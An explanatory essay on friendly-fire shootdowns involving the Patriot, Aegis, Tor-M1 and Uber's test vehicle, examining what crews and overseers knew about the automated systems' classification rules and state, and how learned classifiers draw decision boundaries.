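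Even the hardware of the Patriot's PAC-3 version had little operational testing before the war. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* (2003) reports only four such tests. It gives the results as hits and misses, which show whether an interceptor can destroy its target but not whether the system picked the right one.

### Why the findings did not reach the crews

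During a later Patriot test, in 2006, Hawley noticed a gap in how the Army handles faults found in testing. If the fault is in hardware or software, the program manager has to write a "get well" plan, and an independent evaluator follows its progress. If the fault is in training or procedures, the evaluator can report it to the commands that run the schools and units, but cannot require them to act or even reply.

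Hawley's team reviewed 20 years of human-factors assessments and test reports on Patriot and found that people had often dismissed human performance problems as isolated training issues to fix later. Most were never fixed. Hawley also criticizes his own profession because its specialists kept assessing controls and displays while the operator's job became supervising a computer.

The developers kept working on misclassification, using artificial intelligence and better ways of recognizing targets, but their upgrades did not fully solve it. Information about the problem did not make it into training, tactics or units' standing procedures. Hawley leaves open whether the users never heard about it or heard and did little. Either way, a crew in Kuwait in March 2003 did not have information that others in the Army had written down.

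### What crews learned instead

Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scuds in 1991 made the Army confident in the system's automatic mode, although there were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. Hawley says that over the next decade the culture around Patriot emphasized "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Kahn and colleagues found the same preference in official guidance from 2002, which made automatic engagement the default.

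The Army taught crews to fight an air battle much as it taught them to set up the equipment, by having them repeat a fixed routine until they could do it well. Crews who mastered the routines passed their evaluations and believed they were ready for combat. After the war, the Army's board of inquiry criticized this training for emphasizing "rote drills" over "high-level judgment". The board called Patriot "too lethal" for "crews trained to such a limited standard" and found a "fascination with and blind faith in technology" among developers and users.

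The Army had meanwhile reduced its crews' training and experience, and often put inexperienced people in key positions in the battery and battalion vans. According to the lessons-learned briefing, tactical control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything else in the sky had "atrophied".

Hawley attributes the crews' behavior partly to automation bias. The term fits, but it can make the crews sound more careless than they were. If an army tells its soldiers that a system doesn't confuse aircraft with missiles, it is fairly reasonable for them to believe a missile symbol. Hawley and colleagues cite advice that operators should learn how reliable an automated system is, what causes its errors and in which situations they occur. Patriot crews apparently learned none of this about how the system classified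 targets. Hawley wrote in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) that the most surprising thing about his team's findings was the lack of surprises, and that the crews had done what they were trained to do.

A second operator was little protection against a wrong label. Tim Carey, a vice president at Patriot's manufacturer, Raytheon, told the Los Angeles Times that in a heavy battle both operators have the same display up and work together to confirm targets. They can catch each other's mistakes, but if the software shows the wrong symbol, both see it.

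### Should the tactical director have been punished?

Commanders chose the batteries' mode, so they were better placed than anyone to know the system's state. Yet on April 2 the tactical director ordered the launchers to ready without realizing that, in automatic mode, this would make the system fire.

The Army board recommended a reprimand because it held that the director had enough evidence to stop the engagement after the missiles had launched and failed to do so. Hawley calls this an obvious case of hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was easier to foresee than it was once you know what happened. He considers the reprimand unwarranted because the crews had acted as the Army had trained them and as their commanders expected.

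On the public evidence, Hawley's argument is stronger than the board's. Some contrary evidence existed, including the radar plane's report and the target's speed, which supports the board's view, but the director had only seconds to find and interpret it. Alpha Battery's officers showed that better judgment was possible, but they had more time. Hawley's case is particularly strong because no comparable recommendation is publicly known against the people who had known about misclassification for years. Because the board's report is secret, outsiders cannot check what the board thought the director should have noticed.

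### Hawley's warning of 1992

Hindsight can also make people who say they predicted an accident seem more prescient than they were. Hawley recalls that in 1992, while working on a project for the air-defense community at Fort Bliss, he urged system and training developers to be cautious about automatic mode and "got nowhere". He summarized the research on people and automation in an unpublished paper, which he gave after the war to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry. A technical specialist on the inquiry told him it "predicted everything that happened to Patriot".

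*The Human Side of Automation* is the published version of that paper, but Hawley and his colleagues updated it after the shootdowns, so it is weak evidence of what he wrote in 1992. A better source is Hawley (1994), *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense*, which reports work he did between October 1992 and September 1993. It warns that poorly designed automation can lead to "catastrophic system failure" because operators lose track of the situation and their skills decay, and that these problems often become clearest in critical events and at a high operating tempo. The Army Research Institute, which had paid for the work, sent the report only to a defense archive, so a Patriot officer would have had to go looking for it.

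The warning was about how people would fail. A commander who had read it in 2003 would have had good reason to distrust automatic mode, but could not have learned from it that a Tornado descending toward its base might look like an anti-radiation missile. Hawley writes that human-factors researchers are very good at predicting what kinds of errors people will make, but very weak at predicting when or how often.

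### The same errors in the next test

After the war, the Army developed a software upgrade, Post-Deployment Build 6, to correct many of the problems seen in Iraq. Hawley's team watched a unit prepare for the operational test from fall 2005 to summer 2006. The soldiers completed their training events but did not reach the required level of performance. In the test, engagements of friendly aircraft and the conditions that lead to them, such as lost data links and wrongly matched tracks, were still "all-too-frequent".

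The testers often rewrote events to suit what the crews could do. This kept the test going but made it less informative, because it didn't show what crews would do in situations they couldn't handle. Even so, the Army Evaluation Center concluded that the new software demanded more of operators than the Army's training standard provided. Hawley's team came under heavy pressure to support a conditional release of the upgrade, on the promise that the problems would be fixed later. The release request mostly did not address the problems with training and human performance.

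The Army did make changes in the years after the shootdowns:

- **Consent to fire.** A setting called Weapon Safe requires an operator to consent explicitly to each engagement. It replaced the practice of putting launchers on standby, so crews no longer had to rely on the launchers' status to prevent an automatic shot.
- **Oversight.** The Army added further checks to the chain of decisions that leads to a launch. It also tested a larger command post, similar in concept to the combat information center on an Aegis ship, because two people in a van were no longer enough.
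- **Training.** Trainees now face incidents like those of 2003 and learn how to question the system about its classifications and identifications.

Weapon Safe lets an operator refuse a shot, but only training can teach them when they should. Hawley's team successfully demonstrated a course built around deliberate practice with difficult cases. Units could then acquire the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team thought was the most important part. By 2017 the Army had not lengthened training much and still moved people to other jobs before they became proficient.

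The Army has since tested other upgrades, including one it tested from May 2012 to January 2013, according to DOT&E. Hawley wrote in 2017 that incidents like those in Iraq still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events departed from the script, but he didn't say which tests he meant.

### Three explanations

Researchers have explained accidents like these in three main ways. In each, they hold a different group of overseers responsible for what the crews did not know.

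The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents, which he called normal accidents, are unavoidable in systems that are both complex, meaning their parts can interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, meaning one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Scharre applies this theory to the Patriot shootdowns, and Hawley also calls them normal accidents. The theory fits the F/A-18 shootdown quite well, because that loss required a false or mislabeled track, a mode setting in one vehicle and an ambiguous order from another.

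Perrow's theory of normal accidents fits the Tornado less well, since testers had already found the error. Ding makes this objection, but accepts that the F/A-18 may have been a normal accident if the cause was a false track from radars operating close together. Even the F/A-18 seems a doubtful fit, because Riggs saw false tracks on the battalion's screens before the invasion, so only the combination of events was new. A defender of Perrow could fairly answer that the theory predicts new combinations of familiar faults, but this does not explain why the Army failed to tell crews about the faults it knew of.

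Researchers have studied organizations that run dangerous technology for years with few accidents, such as air traffic control centers and nuclear submarines. These organizations defer to experienced operators, learn from small failures and stay wary when things are going well. Hawley says Patriot units did not meet this standard in 2003 and still did not in 2017.

Kahn and colleagues support this explanation by contrasting the Army's preference for the computer's decision with the Navy's practice on Aegis. The Navy's training manual warned of faulty IFF equipment and described sailors' own training as "a never-ending process". The comparison is limited because ships and Patriot batteries have different crews and jobs. The Navy's approach also failed at least once, in 1988, when an Aegis ship's crew shot down an airliner that the system had correctly shown to be climbing.

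Ding doubts that more experienced crews would have reduced the risk much, given how little time and information they had. He is probably right if the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had only ten seconds. But if the crew had a full minute, as in the British account, knowing about the classification problem would have given them a reason to wait.

Ding's own explanation starts earlier, with how the Pentagon buys software. Under the waterfall model, officials set the requirements first, contractors then design and build the system, and soldiers try it only near the end, when design changes are slow and expensive. Hawley told Ding that an early Patriot interface was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money. Ding thinks earlier contact with users might have led Raytheon to make the classification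 criteria adaptable to the missiles in a particular war, which would have addressed the British complaint that the criteria were too broad.

This is a good explanation of why the rule stayed as it was, but not of why the crews were unaware of the problem. Telling them that an aircraft could appear as an anti-radiation missile would have required no new code. Ding's evidence is also somewhat one-sided. The three accidents he examines all involved systems that users had little part in designing, and his one contrasting case is the flight-planning software that the Air Force used to evacuate Kabul in 2021. Its engineers worked closely with users and fixed an overload within 12 hours, but the software was not used to distinguish friends from enemies.

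Weak organizational practice seems to be the main reason for the crews' ignorance, because the information they lacked already existed and someone only had to pass it on. Ding's theory explains why the crews needed that information.

### When there is no time to judge

The Army's training of its crews has a serious argument in its favor. Patriot's automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, in which operators who stopped to question each symbol might let some missiles through. Hawley warns that people can supervise a system too closely and deny it the autonomy it needs. By that standard, the training was sensible for a heavy missile attack, but the crews fought a different kind of war in 2003.

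Knowledge matters just as much when time is short. A commander who chooses the mode the day before can account for classification errors if someone has passed on the test results. The Defense Science Board expected future wars to involve attacks by missiles and aircraft at the same time. In such a war, it would be dangerous either to trust the system completely or to question every label, so crews would have to know when the software tends to be wrong.

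### Who knew what?

The table gives the most likely answer for each group before the first shootdown, judging from public sources.

| Group | The rules | Their scope | The system state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designers | Yes | Partly, from test results | No, they had to guess how crews would use the system |
| Testers | Probably | Partly, from errors they had seen | Only during their tests |
| Commanders | In outline | Poorly | Partly, since they chose many of the settings |
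| Crews | In outline | Poorly | Partly, depending on their data links |

The entries for scope are the least certain. Testers knew that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but it is unclear from public sources whether they had worked out which speeds and angles of descent were dangerous, or how much crews had learned about the classification criteria.

The Tornado's return might have been safer if the battery's crew had known that a descending aircraft with a dead transponder could look like an anti-radiation missile, even if nobody knew the whole scope of the rules.

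## Is it enough to know the rules?

A Patriot crew in 2003 could have understood every classification rule and still have fired by mistake, because a track might be false or the battery might be in a mode that nobody remembered. Such errors about the system's state played an even larger part in three other shootdowns. In each, a person decided to fire, and the people involved either misread what the system showed them or did not know that part of it had failed.

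### USS Vincennes: a climbing airliner reported as descending

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was in Iranian waters in the Strait of Hormuz, investigating reports that Iranian speedboats were attacking merchant ships. Its crew mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The decision to fire came about four minutes after the plane appeared on the ship's radar, and the ship's two missiles killed all 290 people on board.

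The U.S. Navy's Fogarty report found that the ship's Aegis system had supplied accurate data. Aegis recorded the aircraft climbing, as an airliner would, but the crew reported it descending toward the ship, as an attacker might. The Navy and Congress attributed this mainly to human error under stress. They used the term "scenario fulfillment" for cases where a highly trained crew expects an attack and unconsciously ignores or misreads conflicting evidence.

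Ding's *Machine Failing* puts more weight on the display. Aegis showed an aircraft's altitude but not whether it was rising or falling. Operators had to compare readings taken at different times and work out the change in their heads, on scratch pads or with a calculator. An operator who read 9,000 feet, turned to another track and then read 11,000 could tell that the aircraft was climbing only if they had remembered or written down the earlier number.

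Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the company that built Aegis, had asked for such an indicator in the mid-1970s. Jaffe had served in the Vietnam War on ships with forerunners of Aegis, and recalls "literally screaming" at a boss who would not listen. Jaffe also recalls that the Navy reviewed the software requirements in one meeting of a few hours. Losing the argument may have biased these recollections, but the indicator was missing whether or not they are accurate.

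An operator could have concluded from accurate data that the aircraft was descending in at least two ways. One is by mistaking its range for its altitude. As an airliner takes off and flies toward a ship, its altitude increases while its distance from the ship decreases, so anyone who read the range as the altitude would report a steady descent.

The other involves track numbers, which ships use to refer to the same aircraft when they share data. Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway later reconstructed a sequence in which the Vincennes had numbered the airliner 4474 while a nearby ship, USS Sides, had entered it as 4131. Aegis may have automatically switched the airliner to 4131. By the time the Vincennes crew asked for an update on 4474, the computer had given that number to a U.S. Navy aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. The answer would have correctly described that aircraft as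 descending, but the crew was asking about the airliner. Aegis did not alert operators when a track number changed.

The reassignment may not have happened. Ding treats it as a possibility, and some accounts call it a freak occurrence. It would explain why several crew members reported the same descent, but a simpler explanation is that one person misread the altitude and others repeated it.

The explanations call for different remedies. An arrow showing the altitude trend would have helped an operator who had muddled the arithmetic or read range as altitude. But if track number 4474 had been reassigned, the arrow would have pointed down and given the crew even more reason to believe in an attack. They would have needed a warning that the number now referred to something else.

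The display and the crew's expectations may both have contributed to the mistakes. Later researchers have argued that information overload and awkward displays explain them better than a shared bias does. But when a screen leaves operators to work out the trend, they can more easily find the one they expect. Expectation may also explain why nobody rechecked the report of a descent before firing.

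The Navy's conclusion deserves some caution because its inquiry gave so little attention to the design. According to Ding, the 153-page report refers to the ship's captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA. Earlier testing could not have settled the matter either. The General Accounting Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, found that conditions in the Aegis tests let crews predict roughly where and when a threat would appear and what type it would be. A crew that knows an attack is coming from a given direction has little need to work out whether an aircraft is climbing.

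### Flight 752: a launcher that had lost its bearings

On January 8, 2020, an air-defense unit of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 a few minutes after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. About four hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and its forces expected retaliation. The unit had a Tor-M1, a Russian-made vehicle that carries its own radars and short-range missiles.

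Iran led the investigation, as international rules allow for a crash on a country's own territory. Its most detailed description of the error is in the Civil Aviation Organization of Iran's *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020), and a final report followed in March 2021. The vehicle's computer needs the vehicle's heading to show targets in their true directions, so the crew has to align the system with north. According to the investigators, the crew misaligned it after moving the vehicle, and every direction on the operator's screen was off by 107 degrees. The distances were still right, as they would be on a map that someone had turned on the table.

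When the radar detected Flight 752, the airliner was at a bearing of 143 degrees from the launcher, which is roughly southeast, the direction of the airport. On the screen it was at 143 + 107 = 250 degrees, roughly southwest, the direction of Iraq. It was really flying northwest, away from the airport, but it seemed to be flying northeast toward Tehran. (The two courses in the same document imply an error of 103 degrees, and the final report gives 105, but the picture is the same.)

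The next steps took little more than a minute. The times for the launcher's move and its switch to operation come from the final report, and the others from the 2020 document, which gives a margin of error of three seconds.

| Tehran time | Event |
|---|---|
| 04:54 | The crew moves the launcher 100 meters |
| 06:07 | The crew switches the launcher from standby to operation |
| 06:10:20 | The control tower clears Flight 752 for takeoff |
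| 06:13:56 | The launcher's radar detects it |
| 06:14:21 | The operator reports the target to a coordination center, but the message does not get through |
| 06:14:41 | The operator fires a missile |
| 06:15:11 | The operator sees that the target is still flying and fires another |

Under Iranian procedure, an operator who could not reach the coordination center was not authorized to fire. The Civil Aviation Organization of Iran therefore describes a chain of four failures: the misalignment, the lost message, the wrong identification and the unauthorized launch. If any one of them had not happened, the airliner would have flown on.

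### What Canada disputed

Many of the victims were Canadian citizens or residents, and Canada responded to Iran's account twice. Canada's independent accident investigators had only a limited role in Iran's inquiry. In *Release of Iran’s final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752*, their leaders, Fox and Van Themsche (2021), called the misalignment a plausible explanation but said Iran had provided no evidence for it. They said Iran had not explained how the misalignment arose, what the crew did to check the calibration, or how well trained the operator was. Iran's investigators regarded military activities as outside the scope of a safety investigation, and the Canadians disagreed.

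The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) is the fuller response. Its team of public servants used classified intelligence and consulted experts on missile systems. The team accepted that the launcher was probably misaligned and that the operator probably mistook the airliner for a threat. It found nothing to contradict Iran's claim that the operator fired without approval, and no evidence that anyone had planned the attack. But it rejected one operator's mistakes as a sufficient explanation, and it doubted two details.

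The first was the 100-meter move. A Tor-M1 would normally drive such a short distance under its own power, and the experts said it would not usually need realigning afterward. It could lose its orientation more easily if the crew had powered it down to carry it on a trailer. The launcher had reached the area around midnight, so the misalignment may have been hours older than Iran said, though the team could not confirm this.

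The team also found it hard to believe that the launcher had been on standby until five minutes before the flight took off. Iran's air defenses were at their highest level of alert, and the Guard Corps' aerospace commander said that "fingers were hovering over buttons to fire". Standby probably meant that the radar was off, and if it stayed off until 06:07, the crew had little chance to notice that anything was wrong. If the radar was on before then, the crew had been watching airliners take off from the same airport and appear in the wrong part of the sky. Nine had left since midnight, four of them between the reported move and Flight 752's departure.

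The crew singled out this aircraft when others were flying from the same airport, which FlightGlobal called a "hazy aspect" of the case. The other aircraft's escape is consistent with either account. If the radar was off, the operator would never have seen them, and if it was on, the operator may have reported them and heard from commanders that they were civilian. Canada's team thought such exchanges very likely, in which case the commanders should have noticed that the operator was reporting airliners in positions where there were none. But the team inferred this from what procedure required. Iran gave Canada no access to the launcher's recorders, which might have settled the question.

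The misalignment is also only a partial explanation. According to the experts, it would not have changed the aircraft's apparent speed or hidden that it was climbing. An operator who checked the speed and climb had some chance of recognizing an airliner, although the team did not know how precisely this launcher displayed altitude. The experts suggested that the operator may have become fixated on targets that seemed to come from Iraq. Like the crew of the Vincennes, the operator was expecting an attack and mistook a climbing airliner for one.

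IFF may not have helped. Flight 752's transponder was working, but Russian military interrogators may use a different radio band from civilian transponders, so the launcher may have been unable to query it. Canada's team could not establish whether the launcher had a working interrogator at all.

The coordination center had information that would have corrected the operator. Iran's military had taken over clearing departing flights that morning so that its air defenses would recognize them, and the center had cleared Flight 752. Janes (2020) points out that the center might have realized the launcher was misaligned if it had received the operator's message. A commander of the Guard Corps blamed the lost message on jamming or an overloaded network. Canada's team found no evidence of jamming and thought overload more likely, but it pointed out that an outage should have affected other launchers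 too, which Iran had not reported.

Before the attack on Iraq, the Iranian military had rated the risk of misidentifying a flight from Tehran as low. The final report, as the Aviation Safety Network quotes it, attributes the failure of the safeguards to an "unanticipated error in threat identifications". Canada's team called the failure foreseeable, and its case is stronger. The military's plan relied on telling the air-defense network about each flight and did not allow for operators' errors, so it could not protect an airliner from a launcher that was both misaligned and out of contact.

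### USS Gettysburg: a watch team that trusted a broken IFF

The United States Navy has had decades to learn from the Vincennes, but on the night of December 21, 2024, another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, fired on two American jets. The Gettysburg was protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea against the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen. American jets had attacked Houthi targets that evening, and the Houthis had responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected. The Gettysburg then mistook F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier for more cruise missiles.

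The Navy released its investigation a year later. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, too little cohesion across the carrier's group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning people who would challenge a doubtful decision. This summary leaves out the equipment, but The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which quotes the investigation at length, describes repeated failures in the two systems that should have identified the jets as friendly.

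One was the ship's IFF. Sailors told investigators that it often failed, for example by displaying out-of-date information or not showing Mode 5 replies. The other was Link 16, the radio network that ships and aircraft use to exchange data. Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a blog post on the shootdown, explains that aircraft on the network automatically report their position and identity. According to Marine Corps Times, Link 16 had been unreliable for weeks and was down for about three hours that evening.

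Other sources of information were weak. The ship had reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed and restored it only shortly before firing, and the radar plane overhead was having trouble with its radar. Observers on the Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed.

The Washington Times (2025) reports that the watch in the ship's combat information center changed while the jets were returning, and that the new operators did not know IFF was malfunctioning. The jets appeared on their screens as unknown contacts. The investigators found "multiple data points" that should have shown the jets were friendly, but the operators wrongly took the missing IFF replies as evidence that they were not.

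A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this mistake could matter. Suppose an approaching contact is equally likely to be a friendly jet or a missile, that a working IFF gets a reply from 98 of every 100 friendly jets, and that missiles never reply. The contact does not reply.

| What is true of the ship's IFF | Chance that the silent contact is friendly |
|---|---|
| It is working | 2% |
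| There is a one-in-ten chance that it has failed | 11% |
| It has failed | 50% |

The contact and the screen are the same in every row. The lack of an IFF reply is strong evidence of a missile if the operator is sure that IFF works, but it is no evidence if IFF has failed. Even a modest doubt about the equipment makes the contact more than five times as likely to be friendly.

### Two missiles and almost five minutes

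The Gettysburg fired its two missiles within about a minute. The crew of one Super Hornet saw a missile turn toward them and ejected before it hit. The crew of another used their afterburners and watched a missile pass one or two plane lengths behind them. Marine Corps Times reports that the ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire on it.

A voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." Yet the battle watch captain, the officer in charge of the watch, gave no order to cease fire or break off for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. The War Zone writes that calls to cease fire went ignored or unheard, so other people may have tried to stop the firing. An order after two minutes would have come too late to stop either missile. But until somebody gave one, only the crew's judgment protected the third jet and any others still in the air.

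The Navy later found that a software fault affecting how IFF worked with other equipment extended beyond the Gettysburg and beyond cruisers. An officer told reporters that it was "across the board". A crew on another ship could therefore have known its procedures perfectly and still have been using equipment with the same fault. The Navy said it had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown on correcting Aegis deficiencies, and it has started 15 training initiatives.

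### Was the captain to blame?

The investigators concluded that the captain's decision to fire was "neither responsible nor prudent" and was wrong given all the information available to the captain. But they also found that the captain had a poor grasp of the situation, that the team could not help correct it, and that earlier decisions, some beyond the captain's control, had narrowed the options. Action at several levels could have prevented the shootdown.

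It is difficult to decide what information was "available" to the captain. In the minutes before firing, the captain evidently did not have the most important fact, but the investigators concluded that the captain could have found out about the faulty equipment and the crew's weaknesses, and done something about both. This standard is more reasonable than the one the Army board applied to the Patriot tactical director in 2003, because the Gettysburg's crew had seen IFF and Link 16 fail for weeks. The captain did not need to diagnose the software to treat a missing reply with suspicion.

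Still, people on the ship had not properly reported the failures up the chain of command, and the cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the carrier's group. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded U.S. naval forces in Europe and Africa, accepted part of the blame, writing that he had failed to assess the total risk that had built up in the group. Marine Corps Times reports that the Navy relieved the captain, Justin Hodges, in January 2025. Station HYPO says he handed over command before the investigation was released and did not lose it "for cause". The Navy removed details of any punishments from the public version, so it is unclear how much responsibility it assigned to anyone else.

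### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

A more recent case looks relevant but cannot yet support any conclusion about software. U.S. Central Command reported in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that "Kuwaiti air defenses" mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait on March 1, 2026, U.S. Eastern time, during the war with Iran. Iran was attacking with aircraft, missiles and drones at the time. All six crew members survived, and the command said the cause was under investigation.

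"Air defenses" could mean a missile battery or a fighter. Binnie (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 shot down all three jets. The report was based on people familiar with an initial account, and Binnie describes its claim as uncorroborated. On June 17, Iranian state television broadcast an interview with three masked men who also blamed a Kuwaiti fighter. They said that they had bombed an American base in Kuwait and caused the confusion, but they had an obvious interest in taking credit.

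New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI* connects the loss of the F-15Es to automated systems but leaves open whether a Kuwaiti jet or a Patriot battery shot them down. If a pilot did, the important questions are what the pilot saw, what ground controllers said and whether IFF worked, and a battery's classification software would be irrelevant. Without an official finding, the case should not count as evidence about automated classification.

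### Which knowledge failed?

In the three investigated cases, the missing knowledge was about what a reading referred to or whether the equipment behind it was in order.

| Case | What the equipment showed | What people believed | What they needed to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | A climbing airliner | The aircraft was descending to attack | Which aircraft, or which measurement, a number referred to |
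| Flight 752 | An airliner in the wrong direction | A missile was coming from the direction of Iraq | The launcher was misaligned |
| Gettysburg | Jets without a friendly identification | IFF was working, so the contacts were probably hostile | IFF had failed |

Better knowledge of the rules would have done little to help the people in the table. Aegis had the right altitude for Flight 655, and the operator who shot down Flight 752 broke a rule that would have prevented the launch. The loss of the Tornado in 2003 was an exception, because a crew that knew how broad the missile criteria were would have had a reason to doubt its screen.

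A crew's knowledge of the system's state can go out of date within minutes or be lost when the watch changes. The crew also has no particular reason to look for a fault that leaves the screen looking normal. A blank screen would have alerted the Iranian operator, but the rotated picture of the sky did not look wrong.

One remedy is to compare the display regularly with something whose position or identity is already known. An airliner leaving Tehran on schedule could have revealed the misalignment. The Gettysburg's crew could have queried a jet that was certainly their own, and a missing reply would have suggested an equipment fault. If the Vincennes's crew had asked for the position of track 4474 as well as its altitude, they might have learned that the number now belonged to an aircraft near a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Such checks are easy on a quiet night but much harder in the four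 minutes the Vincennes had, or in the 45 seconds between the detection of Flight 752 and the first launch, so crews have to make them beforehand and pass on the results.

A restriction on firing can also protect people when nobody knows about a fault. Iran prohibited operators from firing if they had lost contact with the coordination center. This rule applied whether or not anyone had noticed the misalignment, but the launcher could still fire if the operator broke it. A lock that only the center could release would have saved Flight 752, but it would also have prevented a crew that had lost contact from shooting down a real cruise missile.

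## What changes when the conditions for acting are learned from data?

Engineers wrote the rules in Patriot and Aegis, but many newer systems include parts that are trained instead. Engineers collect examples, label each with the right answer, and run a procedure that adjusts the software until its answers mostly match. This produces a learned condition for acting, and no document lists which combinations of inputs meet it.

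### How training draws a boundary

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. Suppose engineers want one to pick out threats using three yes-or-no facts about each track: whether it is fast, whether it is descending, and whether it failed to answer an IFF query. The program starts with a fixed value and adds a number of points, called a weight, for each fact that is true.

The weights might all start at zero. For each training example the program turns the score into a probability of threat with the formula 1/(1 + e^−score), which gives 50% for a score of zero. It subtracts the correct answer (1 for a threat, 0 for anything else) from that probability to get the error. Then it lowers the starting value, and the weight of every fact that was true, by a small multiple of the error. If the error is negative, these numbers go up. After many thousands of examples the weights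 stop changing much. Suppose they settle here:

score = −5 + 2 (fast) + 2 (descending) + 4 (no IFF reply)

The classifier labels a track a threat if its score is above zero.

| Friendly aircraft | Score | Probability of threat | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, descending, replies | −1 | 27% | Not a threat |
| Fast, descending, no reply | 3 | 95% | Threat |
| Slow, descending, no reply | 1 | 73% | Threat |
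| Fast, level, no reply | 1 | 73% | Threat |
| Slow, level, no reply | −1 | 27% | Not a threat |

The boundary can be stated as "no reply, and either fast or descending", but nobody wrote that rule. The engineers chose the three facts, the examples and the cut-off at zero, and the boundary followed from those choices. If they raised the cut-off to 2, the only aircraft in the table still labeled a threat would be the silent one that is both fast and descending.

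Although this classifier is learned from data, an overseer can know how it will respond in every case, because the three facts have only eight possible combinations and checking them all takes a minute.

### Why a large network cannot be read this way

Nobody can write a rule that specifies which patterns of pixels show a pedestrian, so engineers train neural networks for such tasks. These networks have millions or billions of weights, arranged in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds up the results and, in a common design, passes the total on only if it is positive.

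In the small classifier, a missing IFF reply adds four points to any track. A neural network doesn't assign a fixed number of points to each fact. A unit that is inactive for one input contributes nothing, however large its outgoing weights, but may dominate the result for another. A missing reply could therefore raise the score on one flight path and lower it on another. The inputs may also be raw radar samples or pixels rather than named facts such as "descending".

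Checking every case is also infeasible. Three hundred yes-or-no inputs have about 2 × 10^90 combinations, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and a camera image has millions of values. Researchers can recover some of what a network has learned by examining its internal activity, but they cannot recover a complete list of the conditions under which it acts.

### Accidental regularities and changed conditions

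Training strengthens a classifier's response to any feature that distinguishes the labelled groups in its examples, even if the feature is unrelated to what the labels mean. Suppose that engineers recorded all their threats during a desert war and all their friendly flights during exercises in Germany. Dust affects radar returns slightly, so it would separate the two groups very well. The classifier would do well on further recordings from the same two places but would mislabel friendly aircraft over the desert as threats. An engineer reviewing the project could not trace this fault to any line of code.

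Transponder maintenance could cause a more ordinary version of this problem. If ground crews had checked every transponder just before the exercises, hardly any friendly aircraft in the data would be silent, and the system would learn to give silence a large weight as a sign that an aircraft is hostile. That weight would be too large months into a campaign, when transponders on friendly aircraft had begun to fail.

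The probabilities in the table also hold only if threats are as common where the system is used as they were in training. Suppose half the tracks in training were threats, but only one in 1,000 is a threat in use. To correct for the change, an engineer would subtract about 6.9 (the natural logarithm of 999) from every score. The score for the fast, descending, silent aircraft would drop from 3 to −3.9, and its probability of being a threat would drop from 95% to 2%. Without the correction, the classifier would still label this aircraft a threat, and about 98 of every 100 such alarms would be false.

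Retraining can fix these problems, but it also moves the boundary in other places. Suppose the engineers add one more example to the classifier above, a slow, descending, silent aircraft that turned out to be friendly. The classifier's error on this example is 0.73. With a multiplier of one half (large, to make the effect visible), the starting value and the weights for "descending" and "no reply" each fall by 0.37. The aircraft now scores −0.1 and is no longer classified as a threat. But the threat probability for the fast, level, silent aircraft has also dropped, from 73% to 57%, although it differs from the new example in both speed and flight path. An overseer who had learned how the old version behaved would have to find out which of those behaviors remained after the update.

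### Uber's test vehicle, 2018

After several accidents, investigators have had to work out the conditions under which a system would act, and these systems usually combine parts learned from data with parts written by people. On March 18, 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The U.S. National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car failed to brake when it should have, so the question is which condition for braking was missing.

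The car's sensors had detected her in good time. *Blind Spot*, a newsletter article on the findings, says that the radar did so 5.6 seconds before impact and that the software first labeled her a vehicle. Over the next few seconds the label changed between car, bicycle and "other". Each change reset the tracking, so the software lost the history of positions it needed to work out that she was moving into the car's lane. Streetsblog USA (2019) quotes the board as saying that the system "was unable to correctly predict the path of the detected object".

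The model never classified the woman as a "pedestrian", apparently because she was not near a crosswalk. According to *Blind Spot*, it used crosswalks as a cue for recognizing pedestrians in the road. That looks like an accidental regularity, since most people a test car meets in the road are probably at crosswalks. But the NTSB said that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", which sounds more like an omission by the designers. Either could have produced the same gap, and the two descriptions don't show which did.

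Uber had written other conditions deliberately. According to techyes (2019), the system waited one second after detecting a likely crash before acting, to avoid braking for false alarms. TechRadar's *Here's what the initial report into the fatal Uber self-driving car crash reveals* adds that emergency braking was off while the computer was driving. Uber relied on the person behind the wheel to intervene, but the system did not alert that person, who was watching a video.

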